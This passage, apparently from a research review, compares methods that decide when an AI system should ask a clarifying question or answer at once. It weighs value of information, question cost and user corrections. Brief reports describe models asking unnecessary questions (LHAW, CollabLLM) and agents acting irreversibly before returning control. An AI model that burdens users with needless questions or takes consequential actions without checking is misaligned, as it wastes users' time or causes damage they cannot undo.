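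The consistency ratings can also distort the belief. Bayes' rule carries the old belief forward, but in question answering REVOIR rates the intents from scratch after each reply, so the new rating has to reflect both how likely the intent was before the reply and how well it fits the reply. The example assumes that it does, which is why the 1947 film stays ahead of the 1994 film after "Cinema". But the published prompt covers only whether the user's replies are consistent with the intent, so a model that followed it closely would give the two films equal ratings. Nonzero ratings for intents that the reply has ruled out also lower the belief in the remaining ones. If the model rates the 1947 film at 10 after "The 1947 original" but gives each of the other four a 1 instead of a 0, its belief in the 1947 film is only 10/14, or 71%.

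### How many model calls one decision takes

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues don't report the number of model calls behind a decision, but their prompts allow a count. Both the consistency rating and the judge handle one intent at a time. If the program rates the same five intents after each imagined reply, without writing new ones, the count is:

| Step | Calls |
|---|---|
| List the intents | 1 |
| Rate the five intents | 5 |
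| Draft an answer to give now | 1 |
| Judge it against five intents | 5 |
| List the questions | 1 |
| Simulate five replies to each of five questions | 25 |
| Rate the five intents again after each reply | 125 |
| Draft an answer after each reply | 25 |
| Judge each of those answers against five intents | 125 |
| **Total** | **313** |

The published token counts are too low for this total. (A token is a word or a piece of a word.) With a small Llama model and the tightest word limits, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues report about 10,600 tokens, apparently for a whole conversation, which included about two questions on average. The fixed instructions for a single consistency rating are about 150 words long, so the instructions for the 130 ratings behind one decision would alone exceed that figure. Either the real program combines or skips many of these calls, or the published figure leaves some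 of them out.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues run the model without randomness in these tests, so identical replies to the same question lead to identical ratings and answers. The 25 replies in the example include only 13 distinct ones, and reusing the results for repeated replies would cut the total from 313 calls to 181. Alternatively, judging each answer only against the intent behind the reply would remove 100 of the 313 calls.

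Dong and colleagues' algorithm needs far fewer calls. With five yes-or-no questions, it makes 17: one to state the belief, one to write the questions, five to predict the replies and ten to restate the belief after each possible reply. Allowing "maybe" as a reply raises the total to 22. In the animal game, the five prediction calls produce 500 simulated replies, one for each pairing of animal and question. The algorithm needs fewer calls because one prompt handles the whole list of animals and because the reward is known, so no judge is needed.

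### Using sampled answers as the intents

A programmer who asks for "a function to search for an item in a list" may not have thought about what it should return. Describing every possible intent would be hard, but a language model can easily write several programs that fit the request. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (Kobalczyk, Astorga et al., 2025) uses such sampled answers in place of the intents, with each program representing a user who would be satisfied with it.

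Kobalczyk and colleagues illustrate this with four programs that search a list for an item. If the item is in the list, one program returns "true", two return its position, and one returns every position where it occurs. The two that return a single position differ only when the item is missing, in which case one returns "none" and the other stops with an error.

The method can then ask the user what the function should return for a particular input. It predicts the replies by running the programs, so it doesn't need a language model to simulate the user. Suppose the input is the list 1, 2, 2 and the item is 2. If positions are counted from zero, as in Python, the outputs are "true", 1, 1 and the list 1, 2. Two programs agree, so the reply would give 1.5 bits of information on average. If the item is 3, which isn't in the list, the outputs are "false", "none", an error and an empty list.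 All four differ, so the reply would give 2 bits and identify the right program.

In their experiments, the model writes five candidate questions, and the user receives the one with the highest information gain. The method then adds the user's reply to the task as a test and discards any program that fails it. In a second experiment, a guessing game about animals, the model lists 20 animals that fit the replies so far, and these serve as the sampled answers.

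The samples need to be varied. Kobalczyk and colleagues tell the model to write a "diverse and representative" list, and this instruction matters most when the list is short. They measured variety by how much information a fixed set of 330 questions would yield about the animals on the list. The instruction raised the average from 0.46 to 0.57 with ten animals, but only from 0.58 to 0.60 with thirty.

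The model's answers may differ because it doesn't know how to solve the problem, rather than because the user's intent is unclear. Kobalczyk and colleagues note that a test from the user can improve the code even when the request is clear, because it gives the model a worked example. A higher success rate after a question therefore doesn't prove that the question resolved an ambiguity.

Their method also does not determine when to stop asking. They subtract a penalty from the information gain, but in the experiments it is the same for every question, so it never affects which question they choose. A model could also use the sampled programs to compare expected rewards, because each program is both a possible intent and a possible answer. If the four programs are equally likely and only the right one earns a reward of 1, answering now is worth 0.25. Asking about the missing item first is worth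 1, so the value of information is 0.75.

### Where the probabilities come from

A program can also weight the intents by their *token likelihood*, the probability that the model would write exactly that text. Many models report this figure, so it takes no extra prompt. Kobalczyk and colleagues compared it with equal weights in the animal game. They scored each method from 0 to 10 by how high the right animal ranked among the model's guesses after ten questions:

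| Model | Equal weights | Token likelihoods | Model simply asks a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6.2 | 4.1 | 4.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6.8 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 6.3 | 3.9 | 5.9 |

With two of the three models, choosing questions by token likelihood worked worse than simply letting the model ask one. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues avoid these likelihoods because they depend on irrelevant features such as typos and text length. A longer description of the same intent usually has a lower likelihood because it contains more tokens.

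Token likelihoods work better for replies if the user can only choose among a few fixed options. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) uses them this way in a version of Twenty Questions. The model generates possible targets, discards those that conflict with earlier replies and gives the rest equal weight. For each target and question, the program then reads the model's probability for each permitted reply.

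These probabilities reveal questions that the user couldn't answer reliably. In Choudhury and colleagues' example, the target is a celebrity, and one possible question is whether this person prefers thrash metal to death metal. The model can't predict the reply even if it knows who the celebrity is, so the question gains only 0.01 bits. Asking whether the person is European gains 0.80 bits. A method that simulates one reply per intent, as REVOIR does, can miss this difference. If the model arbitrarily answers "yes" for some celebrities and "no" for others, the thrash metal question seems to divide them neatly.

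Choudhury and colleagues tested this by selecting questions based only on how uncertain the reply was, ignoring whether the target would determine the reply. With GPT-4o, the share of celebrities identified fell from 86% to 64%. Success fell in all 18 combinations of model and category.

The order of estimation also matters. The model can assume an intent and predict the reply, or imagine a reply and then estimate the intent. With exact probabilities, both orders give the same result, but a language model's estimates generally differ between them. Choudhury and colleagues found that predicting replies from intents worked better in all 18 combinations they tested. GPT-4o identified 93% of the animals this way, compared with 70% using the reverse order.

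Dong and colleagues' algorithm uses both orders. It predicts replies from intents, then has the model estimate the intents again. The Twenty Questions result is only partial evidence against that second step, because Choudhury and colleagues had to measure uncertainty over an open-ended set of targets, which is harder than stating probabilities for a short list.

When an intent has many parts, the program can also give each part its own probability. In Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' household tests, a simulated assistant prepares breakfast for a user with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. One version of REVOIR keeps six complete preference profiles, and another keeps a separate probability for each of 16 preferences. When the model was given no example profiles, the version with separate probabilities satisfied 51.5% of one group of users' preferences, and the version with complete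 profiles satisfied 35.0%. Both versions added each new reply's score to the earlier ones. Rating from scratch instead gave 49.2% and 35.7%, so carrying the old scores forward made little difference here.

### Closed or open questions, one draft or several

Closed questions make the average easy to compute because the program can go through every possible reply. Both Dong and colleagues and Choudhury and colleagues use closed questions for this reason, while Piriyakulkij and colleagues left open questions to future work. REVOIR allows open questions in its question-answering tests by simulating one reply for each intent. Five intents therefore produce at most five different replies, however a real user might word them.

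An open question can distinguish more intents than a closed one. In the search example, "What should the function return if the item is missing?" separates all four programs and gains 2 bits. "Should it return 'none' if the item is missing?" separates one program from the other three and gains 0.81 bits. Kobalczyk and colleagues compared the two kinds of question on 47 competition-level programming problems. At first, about 36% of GPT-4o mini's programs were correct. After four questions chosen by information gain, 75% were correct with closed questions and 87% with open ones. On an easier set of problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo reached about 85% with either kind. The replies in these tests came automatically from a correct program, but a person may find it harder to work out what a function should return than to confirm or reject a suggested output.

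The value of answering also depends on how many drafts the model writes. REVOIR's question-answering version writes only one for each belief. In the example, the first draft named two actors and was worth 0.60. A second draft that also named Sebastian Cabot, from the 1973 version, would score 7 against three intents with a total probability of 0.90, so it would be worth 0.63. Taking the better draft would reduce the advantage of the best question from 0.30 to 0.27. Writing five drafts instead of one for each belief, with a separate call for each draft, would raise the number of calls from 313 to 937.

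## What does a question cost, and what if the user can correct the answer?

To subtract a question's burden on the user from the reward it adds, an assistant needs both in the same unit. Answer quality and seconds of attention have no natural common unit, so whoever builds the assistant has to pick an exchange rate, which is the amount of reward a user would give up to avoid a question.

### Charging by the question or by the word

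Dong and colleagues subtract the same amount for every question, 0.01 or 0.05 in their main experiments. At 0.05, twenty questions cancel out the reward of 1 for identifying the correct animal, and two hundred cancel out the reward of 10 for a correct diagnosis. The deduction is the same whether the user can reply in one word or has to look something up. Dong and colleagues call this a first approximation and leave measuring users' real effort to later work.

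Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also use a fixed penalty per question in their household tests, where the reward is the share of the user's preferences that the assistant satisfies. They set the penalty at 0.0005, so a question makes up for it if it raises that share by at least 0.05 percentage points. They keep the penalty this low because the older methods they compare against don't account for such penalties.

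For question answering, REVOIR charges by the word instead. The user sets one budget for the words they are willing to read in a message, B_read, and another for the words they are willing to write, B_write. If the assistant's message has r words and the user's has w, the cost is

C = max(r − B_read, 0) / B_read + max(w − B_write, 0) / B_write

A message within its budget has no penalty, and a message twice as long as its budget has a penalty of 1, equal to the reward for a perfect answer. If the budgets are 100 words for a question and 50 for a reply, a 120-word question that needs a 60-word reply has a total penalty of 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. The formula also applies to answers, so a long answer that hedges between several readings can lose some of its reward.

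This formula gives no penalty for ten questions of 30 words each, but a penalty of 0.5 for a single question of 150 words. Only the estimated benefit of each question and a fixed limit on questions per conversation keep the assistant from asking many short ones. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues score the finished conversations, however, they subtract a flat amount for each question, so the assistant is scored on a different measure of effort from the one it uses to decide whether to ask.

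Some systems state the penalty for asking in the model's prompt or raise it with each question, but most evaluations only count or cap questions, as Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ask Less, Ask Better*. Their own measure gives each question a penalty of 1 unit, plus as much as 1 more if it is hard to read and as much as 1 more if it wasn't worth asking, for instance because the assistant could have looked up the answer. A model judge scores the question's readability and value. A question that scores 15 out of 20 for readability and 8 out of 10 for value gets a penalty of 1 + 0.25 + 0.2 = 1.45 units.

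### What questions cost real users

Zhang and colleagues tested their measure by showing people pairs of conversations with the same number of questions. Excluding ties, people agreed with the measure about which conversation took more effort 75% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. This is evidence against a flat penalty per question, which gives both conversations in a pair the same score, but it doesn't show that the extra penalties are the right size. In a rule based on the value of information, the extra penalty for pointless questions would also count some flaws twice, because a question that can't improve the answer already has a value of zero.

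A question that is easy to answer seems to burden the user very little. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people make everyday choices with an assistant, such as which earbuds to buy or which apartment to rent. Half of them first answered two questions, each with two options. When asked whether the questions took extra effort, they answered 2.8 on average on a seven-point scale. They were also more satisfied with the assistant than the people who got no questions (5.3 against 4.9).

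The people who had answered questions read the assistant's recommendation for 55 seconds on average, against 81 for the others, and then took 60 seconds instead of 81 to decide whether they wanted changes. They saved about 46 seconds in total, but Zheng and colleagues didn't count the time people spent answering the two questions, which might offset much of that saving. Since everyone in this group got exactly two questions, the experiment can't show how much of a burden a fifth or a tenth would be.

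Poorly chosen questions waste time. In *CollabLLM* (2025), 201 people worked on writing tasks with one of three assistants: an ordinary model, the same model prompted to be proactive, or a version trained to collaborate. The proactive model often asked unnecessary questions. Users spent 10.4% less time with the trained version than with the ordinary model and 15.6% less than with the proactive one, so the proactive model took about 6% longer than the ordinary one. The assistants also differed in other ways, so the questions may not account for all of the difference in time.

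An interruption can take far more time than the reply itself. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites work by Meyer and colleagues, who found that programmers needed 10 to 15 minutes to recover from an on-screen interruption if they were fixing a bug, and 30 to 60 minutes if they were working on architecture or security. A per-word penalty for questions doesn't account for this, because a five-word question breaks someone's concentration about as much as a fifty-word one. But these figures are for people who were busy with something else. A question disrupts someone much less if they have just typed a request and are waiting for the answer.

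People also disagree about when a question is a nuisance. In *EgoAsk* (2026), participants tidied up while a system for household robots asked them about their belongings. One enjoyed chatting while working and felt more interrupted by questions afterward. Another preferred to answer "afterwards, in a comfortable place." A third had already moved on to other objects while the system was still asking about the first.

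So REVOIR's exemption of short messages from any penalty suits a user who is already in the conversation. A fixed penalty suits a user whom the assistant has to interrupt, though its size should depend on what that person is doing. None of these studies measured how much correctness a user would give up to be asked one question fewer. The closest figure is 0.18, Tsvilodub and colleagues' untested estimate of the penalty for asking. Zhang and colleagues report reward and effort separately, along with the exchange rate between them at which two assistants would tie, so they don't have to choose a rate themselves.

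### When the user can correct the answer

The comparison has so far assumed that the conversation ends with the answer. In a chat it often doesn't. A user who wanted the total for Louisville's women's team and got the men's can say so, and the assistant then knows as much as if it had asked. Answering can therefore bring information too, and REVOIR adds the value of that information to the value of answering now:

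V_act = R(a) + Σ_i b(i) P_cor(i, a) [R′_i − C_i]

R(a) is the expected reward of the first answer, a. P_cor(i, a) is the chance that a user with intent i corrects it. R′_i is the expected reward of the second answer, which the assistant gives after the correction, and C_i is the cost to the user of making the correction. A rejected answer earns no reward itself.

Suppose the model believes the user means the men's team with probability 0.6 and the women's with probability 0.4, it can't give an answer covering both, and every reply or correction is clear. Guessing the men's team earns an expected 0.6 from the first answer. The other 40% of users correct the guess and then get the right total, so if corrections cost nothing, answering is worth 0.6 + 0.4 × 1 = 1. Asking first is also worth 1 before subtracting the cost of the question, so answering is better if the question has any cost.

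If a correction costs k and a question costs c, answering is worth 1 − 0.4k and asking is worth 1 − c. More generally, when the best guess is right with probability p, the assistant should ask only if

c < (1 − p) k

Every user has to deal with a question, but only those who get a wrong answer have to correct it. At p = 0.6, asking is therefore better only if a correction is more than 2.5 times as burdensome as a question, and at p = 0.95, only if it is more than 20 times as burdensome. A correction is usually more burdensome, since the user has to read the wrong answer, notice the problem and explain it.

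To find P_cor exactly, the program would have to run the simulated user on every pairing of answer and intent. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues instead use the same value for every answer and intent, one minus the largest probability in the belief. This is exact when the answer is simply a guess at the most likely intent. If that intent has probability 0.6, the guess is wrong 40% of the time.

The shortcut overestimates the chance of a correction when an answer covers several intents. In the earlier example about *Miracle on 34th Street*, the largest probability was 0.45, so the shortcut puts the chance of a correction at 0.55. But the draft answer covered both cinema films, which satisfies 75% of users, so only 25% would have a reason to correct it. The draft alone was worth 0.60, and an answer after a clear correction would be worth 0.90.

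| Chance of a correction | Value of answering now | Value of asking first | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (users the draft fails) | 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.90 = 0.825 | 0.90 | Ask |
| 0.55 (shortcut) | 0.60 + 0.55 × 0.90 = 1.095 | 0.90 | Answer |

The shortcut reverses the decision. It values answering at more than 1, the highest reward any answer can earn, because it adds the reward for a second answer for some users who were already satisfied with the first. It can also underestimate the chance of a correction. If the model is certain of the wrong intent, the shortcut puts that chance at zero, although the user is sure to have a complaint.

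Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR with corrections on CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous questions, each with several possible intents and a reference answer for each intent. A simulated user accepted or corrected the answers, and a model judge scored the final answer from 0 to 1 for correctness. They compared REVOIR with REIGN, a version that values a question by its information gain instead of its effect on the answer. The table gives the results for a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, at the word budgets where each method scored highest with corrections (300 and 150 words for REVOIR, 200 and 100 for REIGN).

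| Method | Corrections possible? | Questions | Corrections | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR | No | 5.2 | 0 | 0.55 |
| REVOIR | Yes | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.57 |
| REIGN | No | 5.3 | 0 | 0.54 |
| REIGN | Yes | 5.7 | 1.3 | 0.58 |

When the user could correct its answers, REVOIR asked less than half as many questions. Even counting corrections, the user had to intervene only 3.6 times per conversation instead of 5.2. REIGN kept asking questions and needed 6.9 interventions for a score 0.008 higher than REVOIR's. A user would prefer REIGN only if avoiding an intervention was worth less than 0.0024 points of score to them. With tighter budgets of 150 and 75 words, REVOIR's score was practically the same, at 0.57, with only 2.7 interventions.

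These differences in correctness are small even for this test, where the same model scored 0.49 when it answered at once and 0.62 when it could see the reference answer. The reduction in effort is clearer, except at the tightest budget, 100 and 50 words. At that budget, REVOIR asked an average of 1.9 questions when corrections were impossible. When they were possible, it asked 1.0 questions and received 1.25 corrections, which raised the total to 2.25, and correctness rose from 0.54 to 0.56.

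### Errors that nobody corrects

The simulated user in these tests rejects every answer that doesn't match what it is supposed to want. Real people catch these mismatches less reliably. Nine annotators played the user in a sample of the conversations and judged whether the last answer would have satisfied them. They agreed with the simulated user on 72 of 89 conversations, but they would have accepted 10 of the 18 answers it rejected. Most of those 10 looked fine but conflicted with what the user was supposed to want.

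In ordinary use, people don't point out most errors. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, had a language model label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. In 79% of the conversations where something went wrong, the user gave no sign of it. Many of these users sent only one message, but even in longer conversations where something went wrong, 50% of users gave no sign. Newer models made fewer errors on a sample of the same requests, and users would probably not point out most of the errors that remained. Some of the silent users may have noticed the error and left, and an assistant that treats the end of a conversation as acceptance can't distinguish them from satisfied users.

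The chance of a correction also varies with the user. According to *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026), the users least skilled with AI left 85.6% of failures unremarked, and the most skilled left 22.1%. If those rates hold in the basketball example with free corrections, guessing is worth 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.144 = 0.66 with the least skilled users and 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.779 = 0.91 with the most skilled. Asking first is worth 1 with both groups, so it gains 0.34 with the least skilled users and 0.09 with the most skilled.

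Programmers are closer to the second group, because they can run the code and see whether it works. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who agreed to share their logs. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns, while users objected to its work after about 46% of prompts. So acting first and fixing later is already the normal pattern, but it is wasteful. Only 59% of the code that agents wrote ended up in the finished work, although misunderstood requests are just one reason for that.

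Asking a question can make later corrections less likely. When Zheng and colleagues planted a violation of the user's stated requirements in the recommendation, 52% of people who had answered questions accepted it unchanged, compared with 39% of those who had not. The effect was strongest for the topics the assistant had asked about, perhaps because people felt that those were settled. In a pilot with 21 people, six found a violated requirement but only one found a factual error. REVOIR's estimate of the chance of a correction depends only on the belief about the user's intent, so it doesn't account for these effects.

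A correction also has to come in time. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, withheld one piece of information from agents on long tasks and supplied it partway through. They counted a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded. On a set of tasks that required several software tools, agents solved 80% when they knew the goal from the start and 40% when they never learned it:

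| Share of the work done when the information arrived | Missing goal | Missing input, such as a data source |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 46% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

An agent that learned the goal 30% of the way through a task got only a quarter of the benefit. Learning about an input near the end was worse than never learning about it, perhaps because the agent then tried to rework something nearly finished. On code-repair tasks, however, a missing rule that arrived 90% of the way through still raised success from 56% to 68%. In the formula, R′ falls as the agent does more work based on a wrong assumption, but how fast it falls depends on what information was missing.

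For an irreversible action, R′ can be zero and the action can also do damage. According to *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), one way agents fail their users is that control may return to the user only after a consequential action has begun or finished. If an agent is 60% sure which of two folders to delete, and the reward is 1 for deleting the right one and −5 for deleting the wrong one, the expected reward of going ahead is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.4. A correction afterward doesn't improve that figure, so almost any question is worth asking.

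### One person, several agents

A question can also delay questions from other people or agents. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) study this in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, where one person supervises several agents, each with its own task. Every task lacks one detail, such as the longest delivery time a purchasing manager will accept. The agent may find the detail in old records, or it can ask the person.

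Time passes in periods. In each one, an agent can search the records once, do one unit of work that doesn't need the missing detail, or wait. It can also submit a question, which stays open while the agent carries on, and withdraw it if a search succeeds first. The person is available in each period with a fixed probability and answers at most one question. The aim is to minimize the expected value of

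Σ_i (w_i T_i + c_i S_i + κ_i Q_i) + η H

For task i, T_i is the number of periods until the task is finished, S_i the number of searches and Q_i the number of questions submitted. H is the total number of answers the person gives. The weight w_i is the penalty for each period of delay, so it is higher for urgent tasks. The other three penalties are c_i for a search, κ_i for the interruption when a question arrives, and η for the work of answering it.

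Wang and colleagues prove that having other work can make it better for an agent to ask its question sooner, even though it could do that work first. Suppose a search costs 0.1 and the other three costs are 1. The person is available half the time, and the records contain the detail half the time, in which case one search finds it. An agent with no other work does better to search first and ask only if that fails, at an expected cost of 3.10. Submitting the question first, and searching only if the person is away, has an expected cost of 3.30.

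With one unit of other work left, searching first costs 3.60 and asking first costs 3.55. Asking first costs less because the agent can do its work while the person answers, whereas a search takes up a period it could have spent working. This holds even though asking first raises the chance that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%. A low number of questions therefore doesn't reliably show that agents are using someone's attention well.

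The person also has to decide which question to answer first. Wang and colleagues prove that no rule that scores each question by its own urgency and the agent's chance of finding the answer alone is always optimal. Their proof uses three tasks with no other work left and a person who is always available. Task A is urgent, with a delay cost of 4, and a search has a 75% chance of settling it. Task B has a delay cost of 1, and a search has a 10% chance of settling it. Task C has a delay cost of 0.5, and only the person can settle it.

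| Open tasks | Expected cost if the person answers A first | Expected cost if the person answers B first |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.10 | 6.14 |
| A, B and C | 7.65 | 7.36 |

With only A and B, the person should answer A, the urgent question, first. With C added, answering A first will probably leave both B and C waiting. The person should instead answer B while A's agent searches, because that search will probably succeed and leave the person free for C. A and B are the same in both cases, so a score calculated from each task alone can't produce both rankings.

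An exact solution for many tasks takes too long to compute, so Wang and colleagues approximate it. They solve each task alone and each pair of tasks exactly, then calculate the extra cost of sharing the person for each pair. If two tasks with delay costs of 4 and 1 both need the person, who is available half the time, the less urgent one waits two extra periods on average, which adds 2 to the cost. The policy adds the single-task costs and the extra costs for pairs to estimate future cost, and uses that estimate to choose each step.

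In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, the policy's average cost was 0.07% above the optimum, and its cost was never more than 1.87% above it. On average, it cost 18.2% less than always asking the most urgent question, 30.6% less than asking in random order, and 28.7% less than searching once and then asking.

Most of that saving comes from each agent weighing its own options well, rather than from coordination. A version that ignored the other tasks' need for the person cost only about 1% more on average. Coordination matters more in larger groups, and with 48 tasks it saved 12.1% in the same comparison. In a trial with language-model agents on four purchasing tasks, coordination made a clear difference only when the person was rarely available and searching was expensive. It saved an average of 11.2% under those conditions, but the saving varied widely over the ten runs.

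In the 864 cases, submitting a question costs 0.1 and answering one costs 0.5. As in the work on single conversations, these costs are assumptions, not measurements of anyone's time. The agents also never act on a guess, so the person never has to correct one. Wang and colleagues name letting agents guess as the first extension to make, since an agent that could guess and redo the work would sometimes not need to join the queue.

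## Does the comparison decide better than simpler rules?

Comparing expected rewards takes from 17 to several hundred model calls per decision, while most alternatives take one or two. The alternatives include never asking, always asking up to some limit, and asking a fixed number of questions. An assistant can also ask until its confidence passes a threshold, or keep choosing the question with the highest information gain. Another option is to tell the model in its prompt that it may ask questions, and let it decide.

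Models that decide for themselves whether to ask sometimes ask too much and sometimes too little. *LHAW* (2026) tested agents on long tasks with missing details and used a model to label their questions. GPT-5.2 asked for unnecessary clarification in 38% of the trials where it asked anything, while the Gemini models asked for too little in 31%. In the planning tasks by Tang and colleagues, four leading models produced an unworkable first plan in 58–98% of tasks. The range was 5–28% when the request contained all the facts, so most of the failures came from facts the models hadn't found out.

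Always asking also has problems. *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that performance on software tasks often levels off or falls as the model asks more questions, because some replies fill its context with irrelevant or unusable information.

### Twenty questions with unequal stakes

Dong and colleagues tested their rule with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the main test, which combines the guessing games described earlier, a model earns 1 point for a correct animal and 10 for a correct diagnosis, minus a penalty for each question. The published scores correspond to ten animal games plus one diagnosis, so a perfect guesser who asked no questions would score 20.

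These are the results for GPT-4.1. The last two columns give the score when each question costs 0.01 or 0.05.

| Rule | Animals: correct | Animals: questions | Diagnoses: correct | Diagnoses: questions | Score at 0.01 | Score at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 1% | 0 | 6% | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Model decides | 68% | 17.8 | 53% | 6.3 | 10.26 | 2.89 |
| Ten questions | 60% | 10 | 78% | 10 | 12.70 | 8.30 |
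| Twenty questions (ten for a diagnosis) | 87% | 20 | 78% | 10 | 14.40 | 6.00 |
| Ask until 90% confident | 59% | 8.5 | 65% | 6.5 | 11.49 | 7.84 |
| Value of information, penalty 0.01 | 76% | 11.8 | 78% | 8.1 | 14.14 | – |
| Value of information, penalty 0.05 | 74% | 11.5 | 78% | 8.0 | – | 9.07 |

The value-of-information rule came a close second at the lower penalty and first at the higher one. The comparison favors the other rules, because the table shows their results at the settings that turned out best. To get those results with a fixed number of questions, someone would have had to switch from twenty to ten as the penalty rose.

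With this rule, though, GPT-4.1 hardly adjusted to the penalty. It asked 11.8 questions per animal at the lower penalty and 11.5 when the penalty was five times higher. It did well in both cases mainly because about twelve questions is a reasonable number at either penalty. Gemini 2.5 Flash cut its questions per animal from 8.5 to 4.2.

The rule took better account of the stakes. When GPT-4.1 decided for itself, it asked almost 18 questions about an animal worth 1 point and only 6 about a disease worth 10. With the rule, it asked fewer about the animal and more about the disease. In one published case, the confidence threshold would have ended the questioning at 90% confidence with a wrong diagnosis of irritable bowel syndrome. Under the rule, the next question had a value of 0.70 and a penalty of 0.05, so the model kept asking.

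Some of the gain may come from better questions rather than better timing. Under this rule, the model writes five candidate questions and simulates the replies to each, whereas under the rules it was tested against, the model writes one question and asks it. With the rule, GPT-4.1 identified 76% of the animals after about 12 questions, while it needed 15 ordinary questions to reach 77%. Dong and colleagues didn't test a method that chooses questions in the same way but uses a different rule for when to stop, which would be needed to separate the two effects.

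The tests also covered flight recommendations and online shopping with deliberately vague requests. On flights, GPT-4.1 earned as much reward with an average of 1.5 questions chosen by the rule as with four ordinary ones. In the shopping task, questions made little difference, and at a penalty of 0.05 never asking scored slightly higher (0.54 against 0.52).

Dong and colleagues say the rule matched or beat the best tuned rival in 18 of 20 conditions. Their detailed tables cover 12 combinations of task, model and penalty. The rule, run at the matching penalty each time, wins seven, ties two and narrowly loses three.

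### When questions become expensive

For Gemini 2.5 Flash, Dong and colleagues also varied the penalty more widely on the combined animal and diagnosis test:

| Penalty per question | Best rival | Its score | Value of information | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Ask until 90% confident | 8.30 | 8.64 | +0.34 |
| 0.02 | Ask until 90% confident | 6.88 | 7.72 | +0.84 |
| 0.05 | Five questions | 3.65 | 5.01 | +1.36 |
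| 0.10 | Ask until 50% confident | 2.28 | 1.38 | −0.90 |
| 0.20 | Never ask | 0 | −0.96 | −0.96 |

The loss at 0.10 doesn't contradict the theory, which guarantees only that the rule does at least as well as answering at once, not that it beats every threshold. The winning threshold was also picked as the best of several settings after the results were in, and when scores are noisy, the highest one tends to overstate how good that setting is.

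The loss at 0.20 is harder to explain, because the guarantee does cover the comparison with never asking. With correct values, the rule could not do worse on average, so either the estimates were wrong or the loss was due to chance.

Bad luck could explain the result. Dong and colleagues don't report the number of games or any margin of error, and a difference of ten percentage points in diagnostic accuracy changes the score by a full point. Their detailed tables also differ from the sweep for the same model and penalty. At a penalty of 0.01, the rule scores 7.38 in the tables and 8.64 in the sweep, while fifteen fixed questions score 5.40 in the tables and 8.10 in the sweep. Both differences are larger than four of the five margins between methods in the sweep.

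Still, there is good reason to doubt the estimates. A yes-or-no question can at most double the chance of a correct guess. Suppose the model gives the most likely animal probability p. The chance that the user says "yes" and the model then guesses correctly is at most p, because the model names only one animal and none has a probability above p. The same holds for "no". The total is therefore at most 2p, so the question adds at most p. With 100 equally likely animals, it adds at most 0.01, or 0.02 if the user can also say "maybe".

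In a published example game, the program valued "Is the animal a mammal?" at 0.26 and its next two questions at 0.22 and 0.20. With a penalty of 0.20, a program that made these errors would ask two questions about each animal, lose 4 points over ten games, and still be far from identifying the animal. At the accuracy and number of questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash reached with a penalty of 0.05, a diagnosis would earn about 3.6 points after subtracting 0.20 per question. The total would be slightly below zero, and one more question in some of the games would produce a loss like the one in the table.

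The same problem appears at a penalty of 0.05 for the animals alone. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked 4.2 questions per animal and got 15% right, averaging 0.15 − 0.21 = −0.06. Guessing immediately would have scored 0.01. The overall score was positive only because the model did well on the diagnoses. Estimation error therefore seems the more likely cause of the result in the last row, although chance may explain part of its size.

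Overestimating the value of a question helped GPT-4.1. With correct one-step values and a penalty of 0.05, it would not have asked about the animals at all, since the first question alone is worth only 0.01 or 0.02, and it would have guessed 1% of them correctly. Instead it asked more than eleven questions, got 74% right and earned about 0.17 per game. The program overestimated what one question achieves but ignored what later questions would add, and at this penalty the two errors roughly cancelled out.

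### Fewer questions about ambiguous facts

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared REVOIR with a wider range of methods, including information gain. The figures below are for Llama 3.1 8B on CondAmbigQA, the set of ambiguous factual questions, in the version where the answer ends the conversation. "Tight" means word budgets of 100 for the assistant and 50 for the user, and "best" means the budgets that gave the highest correctness.

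| Method | Questions | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 0 | 0.495 |
| Ask until entropy is low enough | 3.9 | 0.522 |
| Information gain, tight budgets | 2.0 | 0.526 |
| Information gain, best budgets | 5.3 | 0.540 |
| Model decides | 3.8 | 0.541 |
| REVOIR, tight budgets | 1.9 | 0.537 |
| REVOIR, best budgets | 5.6 | 0.553 |
| Majority vote over 20 samples | 5.6 | 0.564 |
| Model sees the reference answer | 0 | 0.619 |

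Majority voting scores highest. The program runs the model 20 times on the same conversation, counts how many runs ask and how many answer, and has a model judge pick the best output from the majority. This took about 74,000 tokens per conversation, compared with at most 21,500 for REVOIR. Voting with 15 samples scored lower than with 10, so the top score may be partly due to luck.

The gains in correctness are small. With tight budgets, REVOIR was no more correct than the same model deciding for itself whether to ask. It asked half as many questions but used four times as many tokens, which is a good trade if the user's time is worth more than the extra computing.

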